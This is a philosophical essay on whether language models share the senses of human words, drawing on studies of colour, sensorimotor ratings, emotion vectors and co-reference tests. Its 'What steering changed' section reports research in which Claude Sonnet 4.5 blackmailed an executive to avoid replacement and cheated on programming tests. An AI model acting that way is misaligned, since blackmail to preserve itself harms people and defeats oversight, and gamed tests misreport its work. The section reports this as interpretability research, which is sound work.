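Paul Churchland thought that neural networks could make similarity of meaning exact. He treated a network's possible states as a space in which states with similar meanings lie close together. Fodor and Lepore objected that two people could have the same space only if its dimensions stood for the same properties in both. Deciding whether two dimensions stand for the same property, they said, raises the same problem as deciding whether two meanings are the same.

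Laakso and Cottrell answer that the dimensions need not match. They give two networks the same stimuli, measure the distance between every pair of resulting states within each network, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that stimuli that produce nearby states in one network tend to produce nearby states in the other. The networks can have different numbers of dimensions, and shifting, rotating, reflecting or enlarging either space does not change the correlation.

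They tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes. Three codes represented, in different ways, how much light each sample reflected at various wavelengths, and the fourth just numbered the samples from 1 to 627. For each code, they trained five networks from different random starting weights. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same code, above 0.8 between networks that used different wavelength codes, and somewhat lower between networks that used a wavelength code and those that received only the sample numbers.

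The agreement among the wavelength codes is less surprising because the codes were already correlated before training. The networks that saw only numbers are better evidence, since their inputs had almost nothing in common with the other networks' inputs, although the samples were numbered in colour order. All the networks also learned the same five labels. The experiment shows that systems can reach a similar organisation from different starting points when they learn the same distinctions.

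Churchland said in the title of a 1998 paper that he had answered Fodor and Lepore's challenge. They replied the following year that he had missed its point and that nobody had "the slightest idea" how to construct the similarity he needed.

### What distances leave open

A small example shows what Laakso and Cottrell's method can and cannot do. Suppose a system has two dimensions and represents three names as the points in the first column below. The second column shows those points after a quarter turn, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). The third column has the first two points swapped.

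| Name | Original | Rotated | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hesperus" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "Phosphorus" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "Venus" | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In every column, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are √2 apart and each is 1 away from "Venus", so the rotated system has the same structure as the original although all its vectors are different. Its vector for "Hesperus" is the original's vector for "Phosphorus", so anyone who compared the vectors directly instead of their distances would pair the wrong names.

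But the swapped system also gets a perfect score, even though "Hesperus" has taken the place of "Phosphorus", because the three distances are the same in both systems. Adding concepts can make the swap detectable. If both systems put "evening" at (2, 0), it is 1 away from "Hesperus" in the original but √5, or about 2.24, away in the swapped system. If we also add "morning" at (0, 2) and let the swapped system exchange "morning" and "evening", though, all the distances agree again.

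Human concepts are much less symmetrical than this. People eat breakfast in the morning and mostly go to bed at night, and an exact swap is unlikely among thousands of concepts. Still, some of the states have to be tied to something besides their distances from one another. Laakso and Cottrell do this by labelling each state with the stimulus that produced it. The label for a colour sample identifies the thing itself, but the stimulus for "Paris" is a word, so its label identifies only that word and not how the state presents the city.

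We also need a threshold for how far apart two states must be to count as different senses. In a small demonstration in *A Type Theory of Sense*, Poernomo (2026) had a language model continue the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset" in four ways, two about a financial bank and two about a riverbank. Another model turned the continuations into vectors. If continuations less than 0.60 apart are linked, they form two groups, one for each meaning of "bank". At a threshold of 0.40 all four are separate, and at 0.70 they form a single group. Poernomo concludes that a difference in sense is always relative to a measuring instrument and its resolution, and describes the experimental evidence as pilot-stage. A critic could reply that the two meanings of "bank" differ whatever the threshold, and that 0.60 is the right setting only because it gives the answer English speakers already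 knew.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text should come to organise things in similar ways, because both kinds of data come from the same world. If the hypothesis holds for brains as well as networks, it seems to imply that people and models will have the same concepts.

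Critics have also questioned how researchers measure convergence. In *The topology of representational geometry* (2025), Brown and Farivar argued that comparing distances pair by pair cannot capture the shape of a space, and used tools from topology instead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues had already warned that scores based on such comparisons can mislead researchers about how a system works. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and asks researchers to agree on some core principles.

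By 2026 critics were also objecting that existing networks have too much in common for their agreement to reveal much about reality. These networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made with human instruments and for human purposes. Similar data and learning methods might be enough to explain the convergence.

This objection matters less for shared sense than for the hypothesis itself. To share the sense of "Paris", a model has to organise things as people do, and learning from what people wrote is a good way to achieve that, even if the model doesn't discover the structure of reality. The hypothesis has a different weakness here, because Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet and a system that represented only what the world contains would not need to distinguish them. Convergence on the world is therefore evidence of shared reference, but evidence of shared sense would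 require convergence on the distinctions that people draw within it.

### What each account tells an experimenter to measure

The accounts call for different experiments, and a model could pass one and fail another.

| Account | Separates "2³ + 1" from "3²"? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion of difference | Yes | Whether the model can accept a sentence with one expression and reasonably doubt the same sentence with the other |
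| Intensions | No | Whether the model and people pick out the same things across many described situations, including unlikely ones |
| Procedures | Yes | What the model treats as settling the referent, and which corrections it accepts |
| Conceptual role | Yes | Whether the model draws a specified set of inferences that people draw |
| Mental words or files | Yes | Whether the model keeps separate states for two expressions, and whether learning that they co-refer links them |
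| Millian view | Yes, but not two names for one thing | For names, only whether the model's state refers to the same thing |

The criterion of difference and the account based on mental files work best for comparing two expressions within one system. Intensions allow a direct comparison between a person and a model, but they are too coarse for arithmetic. Procedures and conceptual roles are fine enough and can be compared across systems, provided the experimenter says in advance which steps or inferences have to match. That is fairly easy for "3²", but for "red" or "fear" the experimenter has to decide whether a match requires recognising the colour by sight or knowing how fear feels.

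## Whether perception and feeling are part of the sense of human words

People who can see know red as the colour that looks a certain way, and people who have been afraid know fear partly by how it feels. If these ways of knowing belong to the senses of "red" and "fear", a model trained only on text can't share those senses, even if it uses the words perfectly. Philosophers developed accounts of what such a way of knowing might be while debating whether the mind is physical.

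### Mary and the colour red

In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Jackson thought that if she left the room and saw a ripe tomato, she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

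Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that Mary gains a new concept, not knowledge of a new property. In the room she could think of a certain brain state in scientific terms. Outside, she enters that state herself and can recognise it when it recurs. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal concept" for a concept that someone acquires by having the experience it is about. Mary could have the experience and rationally wonder whether it was the one in her textbooks. By the criterion of difference, her two concepts therefore differ in sense, though they refer to the same brain state if Loar is right.

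The comparison with Hesperus and Phosphorus is inexact because those names present Venus through two different properties of the planet. If Mary's new concept presented the brain state through a further property, such as its feel, Jackson could ask whether that property was physical, and Loar would be no closer to answering him. Loar replied that the concept involves no further property. His starting example was someone who notices an unfamiliar succulent in the California desert and learns to recognise others of its kind without having a name or description for it. For Loar, a phenomenal concept is a similar ability, except that Mary recognises her own experience.

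Mary's new concept is therefore about an experience, whereas the word "red" applies to tomatoes. The experience could belong to the sense of the word only if people use it to think of the colour, as the colour that looks like *this*. In Martine Nida-Rümelin's version of the story, Marianna leaves black-and-white surroundings for a room full of coloured patches, and nobody tells her which colour is which. She can look at one patch, think of "that colour", and reasonably doubt whether it is the one people call red. So she has two ways of thinking of red, and she attaches the word to the one she acquired first, from books.

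### Using colour words without seeing colours

The main objection to including experience in a word's sense is that people without the experience seem to share the ordinary concept. In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009), Derek Ball applied Burge's deference argument to Mary. Inside the room, Mary can believe that seeing red differs from seeing green, and can agree about this with colleagues who have seen both. She can also wonder what seeing red is like and, after leaving, say that she now knows what she was wondering about. That remark makes sense only if she uses the same concept before and after she leaves.

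One reply distinguishes having a concept from mastering it. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis, but his doctor understands it better, and perhaps Mary moves from the patient's position to the doctor's when she first sees colour. On this view, experience can improve mastery of a concept, but that doesn't settle whether what experience adds is part of the word's sense. If a word's sense is what competent speakers have in common, and some competent speakers have never seen a colour, then this kind of mastery requires more than grasping the sense.

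Frege observed in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that a colour-blind man can talk about red and green by relying on the distinctions other people draw or by making a physical test. Frege thought that colour words often stand for an objective quality of things, even though we usually recognise that quality by a sensation. The sensation itself is what he called an idea, because nobody can compare their own with anyone else's.

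The look of red is different from the ability to recognise red by sight. The ability is public in a way that the look is not, because two people can check whether they pick out the same tomatoes. A follower of Frege could therefore include the ability in the sense of "red" and leave out the look. That would satisfy Harnad, who wanted words to rest on an ability to sort sensory input. A model with a camera could then meet the requirement without any experience of colour.

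### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth are the nearest human comparison to a model that has learned about colour from language. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University tested what people know about how animals look, comparing 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people (20 and 35 people). The participants ranked animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the animal whose shape was unlike the others. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour.

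Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, but they did not. The pattern of disagreement suggested that blind participants were inferring appearance from the kind of animal. For example, they judged that bats have the texture of mammals but the shape of birds.

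In a second study, published in 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues examined colour in more depth. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, because a banana's colour depends on the kind of thing it is and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. The groups also drew similar conclusions about invented objects and gave similar explanations for their conclusions.

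The facts on which the groups differed seem to matter less to the sense of "yellow" than the understanding they shared. Someone who has never heard what colour bananas are is missing a fact about bananas, whereas someone who thought an object could be both yellow all over and blue all over would be missing something about "yellow". Blind speakers may therefore have most of the public sense of colour words. Conceptual role theorists can explain this, since blind speakers grasp most of the inferences that involve those words.

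Yanchao Bi's group in Beijing scanned blind and sighted people to find where the brain stores knowledge of the colours of objects (Xiaoying Wang et al., 2020). Some regions supported this knowledge only in sighted people, but a region towards the front of the left side of the brain (in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe) supported it in both groups. The researchers concluded that the brain has at least two forms of such knowledge, one from the senses and another from language and reasoning.

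A sighted person thus seems to know the colour of a rose in two forms, one from sight and one from language. These look like good candidates for two modes of presentation, and a model trained on text could at most have something like the second. But they may not both belong to the sense of "red". Blind and sighted people talk to each other about ripe tomatoes without noticing any difference in what they mean, which suggests that the form they share is enough for the word's public meaning.

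Blind people's success doesn't guarantee that a language model will do as well, because they lack only one sense and a text-only model lacks all of them. Blind people can touch the banana, feel warmth from a lamp and ask why a shirt doesn't match, and they know from experience what it is to perceive something.

### Sensory and motor ratings

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much about the meaning of words can be learned from language alone. (This is a different group from the one behind the reverse-dictionary study.) They asked four models to rate English words that people had already rated for two large collections. The first, the Glasgow Norms, has ratings from 829 people. The researchers used its ratings of 5,553 words on seven scales, such as how pleasant the thing is, how exciting,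 and how easy to imagine. For the second, the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. The researchers used the 4,442 of its words that also appear in the Glasgow Norms.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini also trained on images. GPT-3.5's average ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. For excitement, both models' correlations were 0.64. Correlations were significantly weaker on the sensory and motor scales, though GPT-4's still reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm.

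People also disagree with each other about such ratings, so the researchers asked whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's ratings did. They tested four models, which gave four comparisons for each scale.

| Type of scale | Number of scales | Comparisons with no evidence that the model was less human-like than a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 | 16 of 28 |
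| Sensory | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. Xu and colleagues then examined whether training on images explained its advantage. They measured how strongly each of the 18 scales correlates with vision in human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine, for example, and almost zero for taste. GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 on the more visual scales, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales. In the comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides image training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. But a general improvement in ability would not obviously favour the visual scales.

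It is less clear how much these ratings reveal about sense. The researchers first asked the models how strongly they experienced things by smell or movement, but kept getting replies that the models had no body. They then asked how strongly human beings experience those things, so a wrong rating is an error about people. Mary could have answered that question from her books without knowing what it is like to see red.

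A later experiment supports this reading. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on examples of the human ratings. This raised the correlation between the distances separating words in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings from 0.19 to 0.72. The training added no sensory input, only numbers that people had supplied. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words, to 0.58. Training on the same sort of knowledge as questions and answers helped much less, so part of what the model had lacked was skill at the rating task.

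### Newer models

*Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* tested four models on 385 words from the Lancaster Norms, and the more recent models came closer to the human averages. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* had four models rate 695 words that children learn early. Their ratings were close to people's even for how easily a human body can interact with a thing, a judgment that might seem to require a body.

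The gap is much wider when models have to decide what to mention. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 293 abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, feelings and other inner states, social content, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did. They also differed from people in which words drew which kinds of answer. No model's correlation with the human pattern exceeded about 0.38, whereas the estimated correlation between two groups of people is 0.97. Larger models did no better than small ones.

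When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named scales, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. Larger models did do better. So the models have much of the information but, unless asked for it, don't use it as people do.

The listing task measures what comes to mind, and Frege would have counted much of that as ideas rather than sense. But if people regularly connect a word with how something feels, while models regularly connect it with other words, the word's conceptual role differs between them. A conceptual role theorist can't dismiss that difference as easily as Frege could.

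### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotion words are harder still. A blind person can defer to sighted people, who can check by looking, about which things are red. People apply "fear" to others based on what they do and say, but they can also know their own fear by feeling it. In the sensorimotor study, the models did well at rating how pleasant or exciting a word is, but three of the four fell short on sensations inside the body, which are also part of emotion.

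*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a model represents such words internally. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels that emotion. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, thoughts and circumstances.

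The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal states over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. For an emotion *e*, they then calculated

**v**ₑ = **m**ₑ − **m**,

where **m**ₑ is the average state for stories about *e* and **m** is the average across all the emotions. Finally they removed the directions along which the model's states vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues. What remained was one direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

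The vectors responded sensibly to new texts. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams strengthened the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the user is cheerful and only one digit of the message changed.

The arrangement of the vectors also resembles what psychologists have found in people. Fear lies near anxiety, and sadness near grief. The direction along which the vectors differ most accounts for 26% of their variation and runs roughly from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. The next accounts for 15% and runs roughly from calm to intense. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along the first direction correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81, and positions along the second with the intensity ratings at 0.66.

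Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, and suggested that much simpler representations of words might show something similar. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, largely supports this suggestion. He repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The pleasantness correlation was 0.72, and it was already 0.48 in the vectors the model looks up for tokens before it uses any context. Intensity was less stable, appearing only in later layers and with the full set of emotions. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) also found a clear dimension of pleasantness in two smaller models, but how well a dimension matched intensity depended on which model had written the stories.

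### What steering changed

The steering results show that the emotion vectors affect the model's behaviour as well as having a meaningful geometry. In one scenario, the model plays a company's assistant and learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. When Sofroniew and colleagues added a small amount of the "desperate" vector, the rate rose to 72%. When they subtracted that vector or added "calm", the rate fell to zero. They used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

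They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. In some of these runs, it cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate.

Other vectors had effects that pleasantness alone would not predict. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering against "nervous" increased it, and the model then wrote confidently, with few moral doubts. With a lot of "angry" added, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it for blackmail, and so lost its leverage.

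These effects resemble what emotions do to people, which differs somewhat from what emotion concepts do. Someone who thinks about desperation infers that desperate people take risks, but doesn't usually start taking risks. A language model, however, produces an assistant's words by working out what such a character would write, so representing the assistant as desperate and making it act desperately may be the same event. Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that the term does not imply any feeling.

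### Emotion, concept or situation?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), two psychologists who study emotion, think even that term goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that emotions have two main functions, which are to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the individual and to reorganise how the individual deals with it. When a person is frightened, their attention narrows to the threat, they make decisions faster, and their body prepares to act. These changes last for some time after the first alarm.

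Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence of the first function in Claude and little of the second. Claude's emotion vectors respond to the emotional significance of a situation. But brain studies have not found one consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, and fear seems to differ between people and between occasions. Goldenberg and Gross therefore think a single stable vector for fear looks more like something the model has learned about a word's meaning than like an emotion. On the second function, they say that the model performs the same fixed computation at every step, and that its emotion vectors influence the output as any other feature of the context would.

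Part of this last point can be tested. The structure of the computation is fixed, but how much each earlier token influences the current one depends on the model's internal states. Researchers could measure whether steering a model towards fear makes it draw more heavily on the threatening parts of a text.

The critique supports the claim of shared sense more than it counts against it. If the "afraid" vector is a learned representation of what "afraid" means, it meets the requirement for sharing the word's sense. A person's concept of fear should also stay fairly stable while their episodes of fear vary, because otherwise they could not apply it to all of them.

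*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises a problem that matters more here. Stories about frightened people are mostly about dangerous situations, so the method can't distinguish a representation of fear from a representation of those situations. This is the heart and kidney problem again. The Tylenol example illustrates it, because somebody in that message is in danger but nobody is afraid. The vector may stand for danger, fear that the situation calls for, or the alarm the assistant is about to express. Someone who understands all three descriptions could accept one and doubt the others.

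### What a state labelled "fear" could share with the word

First, a state labelled "fear" could refer to fear in other people. The training text contains the words of many frightened people, and a state that carries information about their fear and helps the model predict what they do next meets much of what externalists require for reference. To show that the state refers to fear rather than danger, researchers would have to look at cases where only one is present, such as a man terrified of a moth or a child playing happily on a railway line.

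It could also share the conceptual role of "fear", but that takes more than a matching position on scales of pleasantness and intensity, since rage is unpleasant and intense too. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) gives several pairs of emotions that these scales would not distinguish. Anger responds to a slight against oneself, while indignation responds to the breaking of a norm. Fear has a definite, present object, while anxiety may concern something vague and in the future. A state that shared the role of "fear" would have to reflect these distinctions. The steering results suggest that Claude's vectors represent more than pleasantness and intensity, but they don't yet show that the roles match this closely.

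Third, the state might present fear in the way someone who feels it knows it. On Loar's account, a phenomenal concept of fear is an ability to recognise the feeling by having it, so nothing that had never felt fear could have one. Whether this way of knowing is part of the public sense of "fear" depends on the same considerations as whether the look of red is part of the sense of "red". If it is, nobody can show that a model shares the whole sense without first showing that it feels fear; otherwise, a model could share the whole sense without feeling anything.

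If a model's internal concept shares a human word's reference and role, it does not follow that the model has the perception or feeling people associate with the word. A state can refer to fear without being fear, just as it can refer to Paris without being a city. Studies of blind people show that someone can learn much of a colour word's role without the experience sighted people associate with it.

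Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the same vectors represent the emotions of any speaker, whether the user, the assistant or a character in a story. If activity in the "afraid" vector were enough for feeling afraid, the model would feel fear whenever it read a ghost story. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than staying active as a mood does. The researchers looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion but found no convincing evidence of one.

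Fear and the concept of fear have different roles. The role of fear includes the changes in attention and readiness that Goldenberg and Gross describe. A model that perfectly matched the role of the concept could infer what follows from someone's being afraid. Some philosophers hold that an emotion is whatever plays a certain causal role, and they may think that a close enough match in role would settle the matter, but they have in mind the role of fear rather than the role of the concept.

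## Behavioural tests with different expressions for one thing

Experiments on sense are simpler with names of people and cities than with "fear", because the names raise fewer questions about feeling. In the most direct experiments, a researcher asks a model the same question using two expressions for one thing and compares only the written answers.

A model that knows that *A* is *B* should be able to use either name to state the ordinary facts it knows about the thing. For example, anyone who knows that George Orwell was Eric Blair, and that Orwell was born in India, can say where Blair was born. A model that respects sense as well as reference should substitute one name for the other in ordinary sentences, but not in opaque contexts such as belief reports.

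| Carries facts across in ordinary sentences | Refuses the swap in belief reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model knows the identity and distinguishes the two expressions |
| Yes | No | The model treats the expressions as interchangeable everywhere |
| No | Yes | The model doesn't know the identity, or can't use it |
| No | No | The model is unreliable, and its answers reveal little about sense |

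We learn little from testing a model on belief reports if it can't swap two names for the same thing in ordinary sentences. A model that has never connected the names will treat them as names for different things in every sentence, whether or not it understands belief.

### Rewordings that the model writes itself

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, based an early test on Frege's distinction, using a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. A person who understands both "the morning star" and "the evening star" may still answer questions about them differently if they don't know that the two are the same object. To avoid this problem, they had the model produce the alternative wordings itself, as English paraphrases or as translations into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. If the model translates an English sentence into German, it should treat the two sentences as equivalent.

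They then gave the model both versions of each question and calculated

*C* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ\*),

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ\* are the answers to the two versions of question *i*, and *f* is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Agreement is separate from accuracy. A model that gives Morocco's capital as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German is wrong both times but consistent. Because the model's answers vary a little by chance, they also asked the same English questions twice as a baseline.

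The questions covered atomic numbers, writers' birth years, company headquarters and Olympic medallists. Among English paraphrases, agreement was lowest for questions about downhill skiing medallists, where the model's answers matched 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the wording stayed the same. For one 1988 medal, the model named Brigitte Oertli under the first wording and Karin Dedler under the second. It was right about these medallists less than 38% of the time, so the new wording often changed a guess rather than preventing the model from recalling a fact it knew.

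Poor translation explains little of the inconsistency. Native speakers judged the translated question templates largely correct. Agreement on standard benchmarks usually fell when Ohmer and colleagues replaced the model's translations with existing reference translations. The model was also more consistent when it was right than when it was wrong. This suggests it had sometimes learned the right answer separately in each language, since separately learned answers are less likely to match when they are wrong. It also tended to do better when the language matched the subject. Its accuracy on questions about Dutch writers was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across the five languages.

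These results are about the form of a question more than about sense. The factual tests reworded the sentence around the name, so the model did not have to connect two names for one thing, such as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Someone fluent in English and German could not rationally accept a sentence and doubt its exact translation, so by the criterion of difference the results do not show that the versions differ in sense. Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that they use "sense" loosely.

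### Standard names and alternative names

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026), the name itself varies and the rest of the question stays fixed. The pairs come from Wikipedia, which sends a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The article's title is the standard name, and the researchers chose 33 categories of redirect that supply genuine variants. They combined these with 14,672 facts from the database Wikidata to make 15,888 pairs of questions, and tested 13 models. The open model Pythia-12B gave these answers:

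| Standard name | Alternative | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Guetta | Jack Back | Occupation | "DJ" (right), "actor" (wrong) |
| José García Castro | Pepillo II | Sport | "baseball" (wrong), "soccer" (right) |
| J. M. Coetzee | J M Coetzee | City of birth | "Cape Town" (right) both times |
| Stan Coveleski | Stan Covaleski | Occupation | "baseball player" (right), "actor" (wrong) |

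Nishida and colleagues count a pair as consistent if the model's answers are both right or both wrong, even if the two wrong answers differ. They therefore report separately on the pairs where the model was right under the standard name. In a preliminary test with 14,489 pairs, Pythia-12B was right under only one name in 23.7% of them. But their counts imply that when it was right under the standard name, it was wrong under the alternative about 40% of the time.

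In the main experiment, models were most consistent across spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop. They were much less consistent across alternative names and abbreviations, especially initials such as "NYT". Longer versions of a name caused fewer inconsistencies, perhaps because they often contain parts of the shorter one. Consistency across common errors, including misspellings, was mostly in between. Larger models were more consistent within several families, but not in every family or category. GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model in the study, was also inconsistent.

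Spelling variants are a useful control because "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" don't differ in sense for anyone who knows how people write initials. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" are closer to Superman and Clark Kent, since a listener could know the music released under each name and be surprised to learn that one man made both. We would expect the contrast between the two categories if models kept separate information under names that differ in sense, but also if they only recognised similar spellings.

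The test assumes that the model has learned that the names refer to the same thing. Nishida and colleagues checked this for Pythia-12B with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" Its accuracy on true pairings and its accuracy on false ones averaged 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it accepted only a third of the true pairings. Some of its inconsistency may therefore arise because it hasn't learned that the names refer to the same thing, just as astronomers once didn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A yes-or-no question may also be a poor way to test what a model like this has learned, since its developers trained it only to continue text.

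### The reversal curse

A model can also learn an identity in one order and fail to apply it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities, each paraphrased many times. For facts that always put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description. For facts that always put the name first, it never produced the right name from the description, and did not rate that name as more probable than a random one.

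The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

This is probably not a Frege case, although it looks like one. "*A* is *B*" and "*B* is *A*" contain the same two expressions with the same senses, so nobody who understands both sentences could rationally accept one and doubt the other.

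The models also reversed a fact easily when it appeared in the prompt. If a difference in sense had caused the failure, they should have had trouble there too. Berglund and colleagues suggest instead that training on "*A* is *B*" changes how the model processes *A* so that it predicts *B*, but doesn't teach it to predict *A* from *B*. People have a weaker version of this problem when they recite the alphabet backwards.

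Later work supports an explanation based on how models learn. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' ability to reverse facts. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each entity its own vector instead of a spelled-out name. Standard models then learned to reverse facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that equals 1 when the right answer always ranks first. When each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to zero.

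Wang and Sun think a model represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, but fails to connect the two representations. They compare this with reading about Paris as an Olympic host and as a centre of the French Revolution, where people connect both descriptions to one city. The Paris example involves two senses, but each entity in their experiments had only one name. The nearest human case is Peter, who has two mental files labelled "Paderewski". Peter keeps his files apart because he thinks there are two men, whereas the model's split depends only on where the name comes in the sentence.

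Even a model that reverses facts correctly may not have connected the two directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words. On the invented celebrities, reversal accuracy rose from almost nothing to 86.4% with one training method and 45.0% with another. It stayed at zero when the models never had to restore the entity that the reversed question would ask for. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple probe could not distinguish the step between them from steps to certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored the fact and its reverse as separate entries, though a more complicated connection could exist. Consistent answers about "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" might likewise come from two sets of facts learned separately,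 so researchers also need to compare a model's internal states for one entity under different names.

### Substitution in belief reports

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tests substitution in opaque contexts on two older models, GPT-2 and BERT. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" must both be true or both be false. But "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true when "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. The test includes only pairs of expressions that the model could itself identify as referring to the same thing.

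A probe on the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of sentence pair perfectly, but a verb such as "wants" was enough to tell them apart. The researchers then put both kinds of verb in every sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", so the probe had to detect which name had changed. Its accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, close to chance.

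That is weak evidence about language models in general, because current models are far more capable and a simple probe may miss information that a model uses. The right answer is also debatable. If she wants to meet that man, then in one ordinary sense she wants to meet the first person in space, whether or not she would describe him that way. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* acknowledges that people without training in the task would probably call the sentences equivalent.

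For the best-known recent test of belief reports, *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) instead wrote questions about belief, knowledge and fact, and they published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In some questions, a user states a false belief and asks the model whether the user believes it, and the right answer is yes. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, newer models in the study answered correctly 95% of the time about other people's false beliefs but only 62.6% of the time about the user's own.

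The models included GPT-4o, so the figures describe systems from early 2025 or before. The same models handled false beliefs well when somebody else held them, which suggests that many of the failures came from a tendency to correct the user. Suzgun and colleagues did not swap co-referring names. A model has to recognise that people can believe falsehoods before it can handle Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman, but it could recognise this and still treat "Superman" and "Clark Kent" as interchangeable after "believes that".

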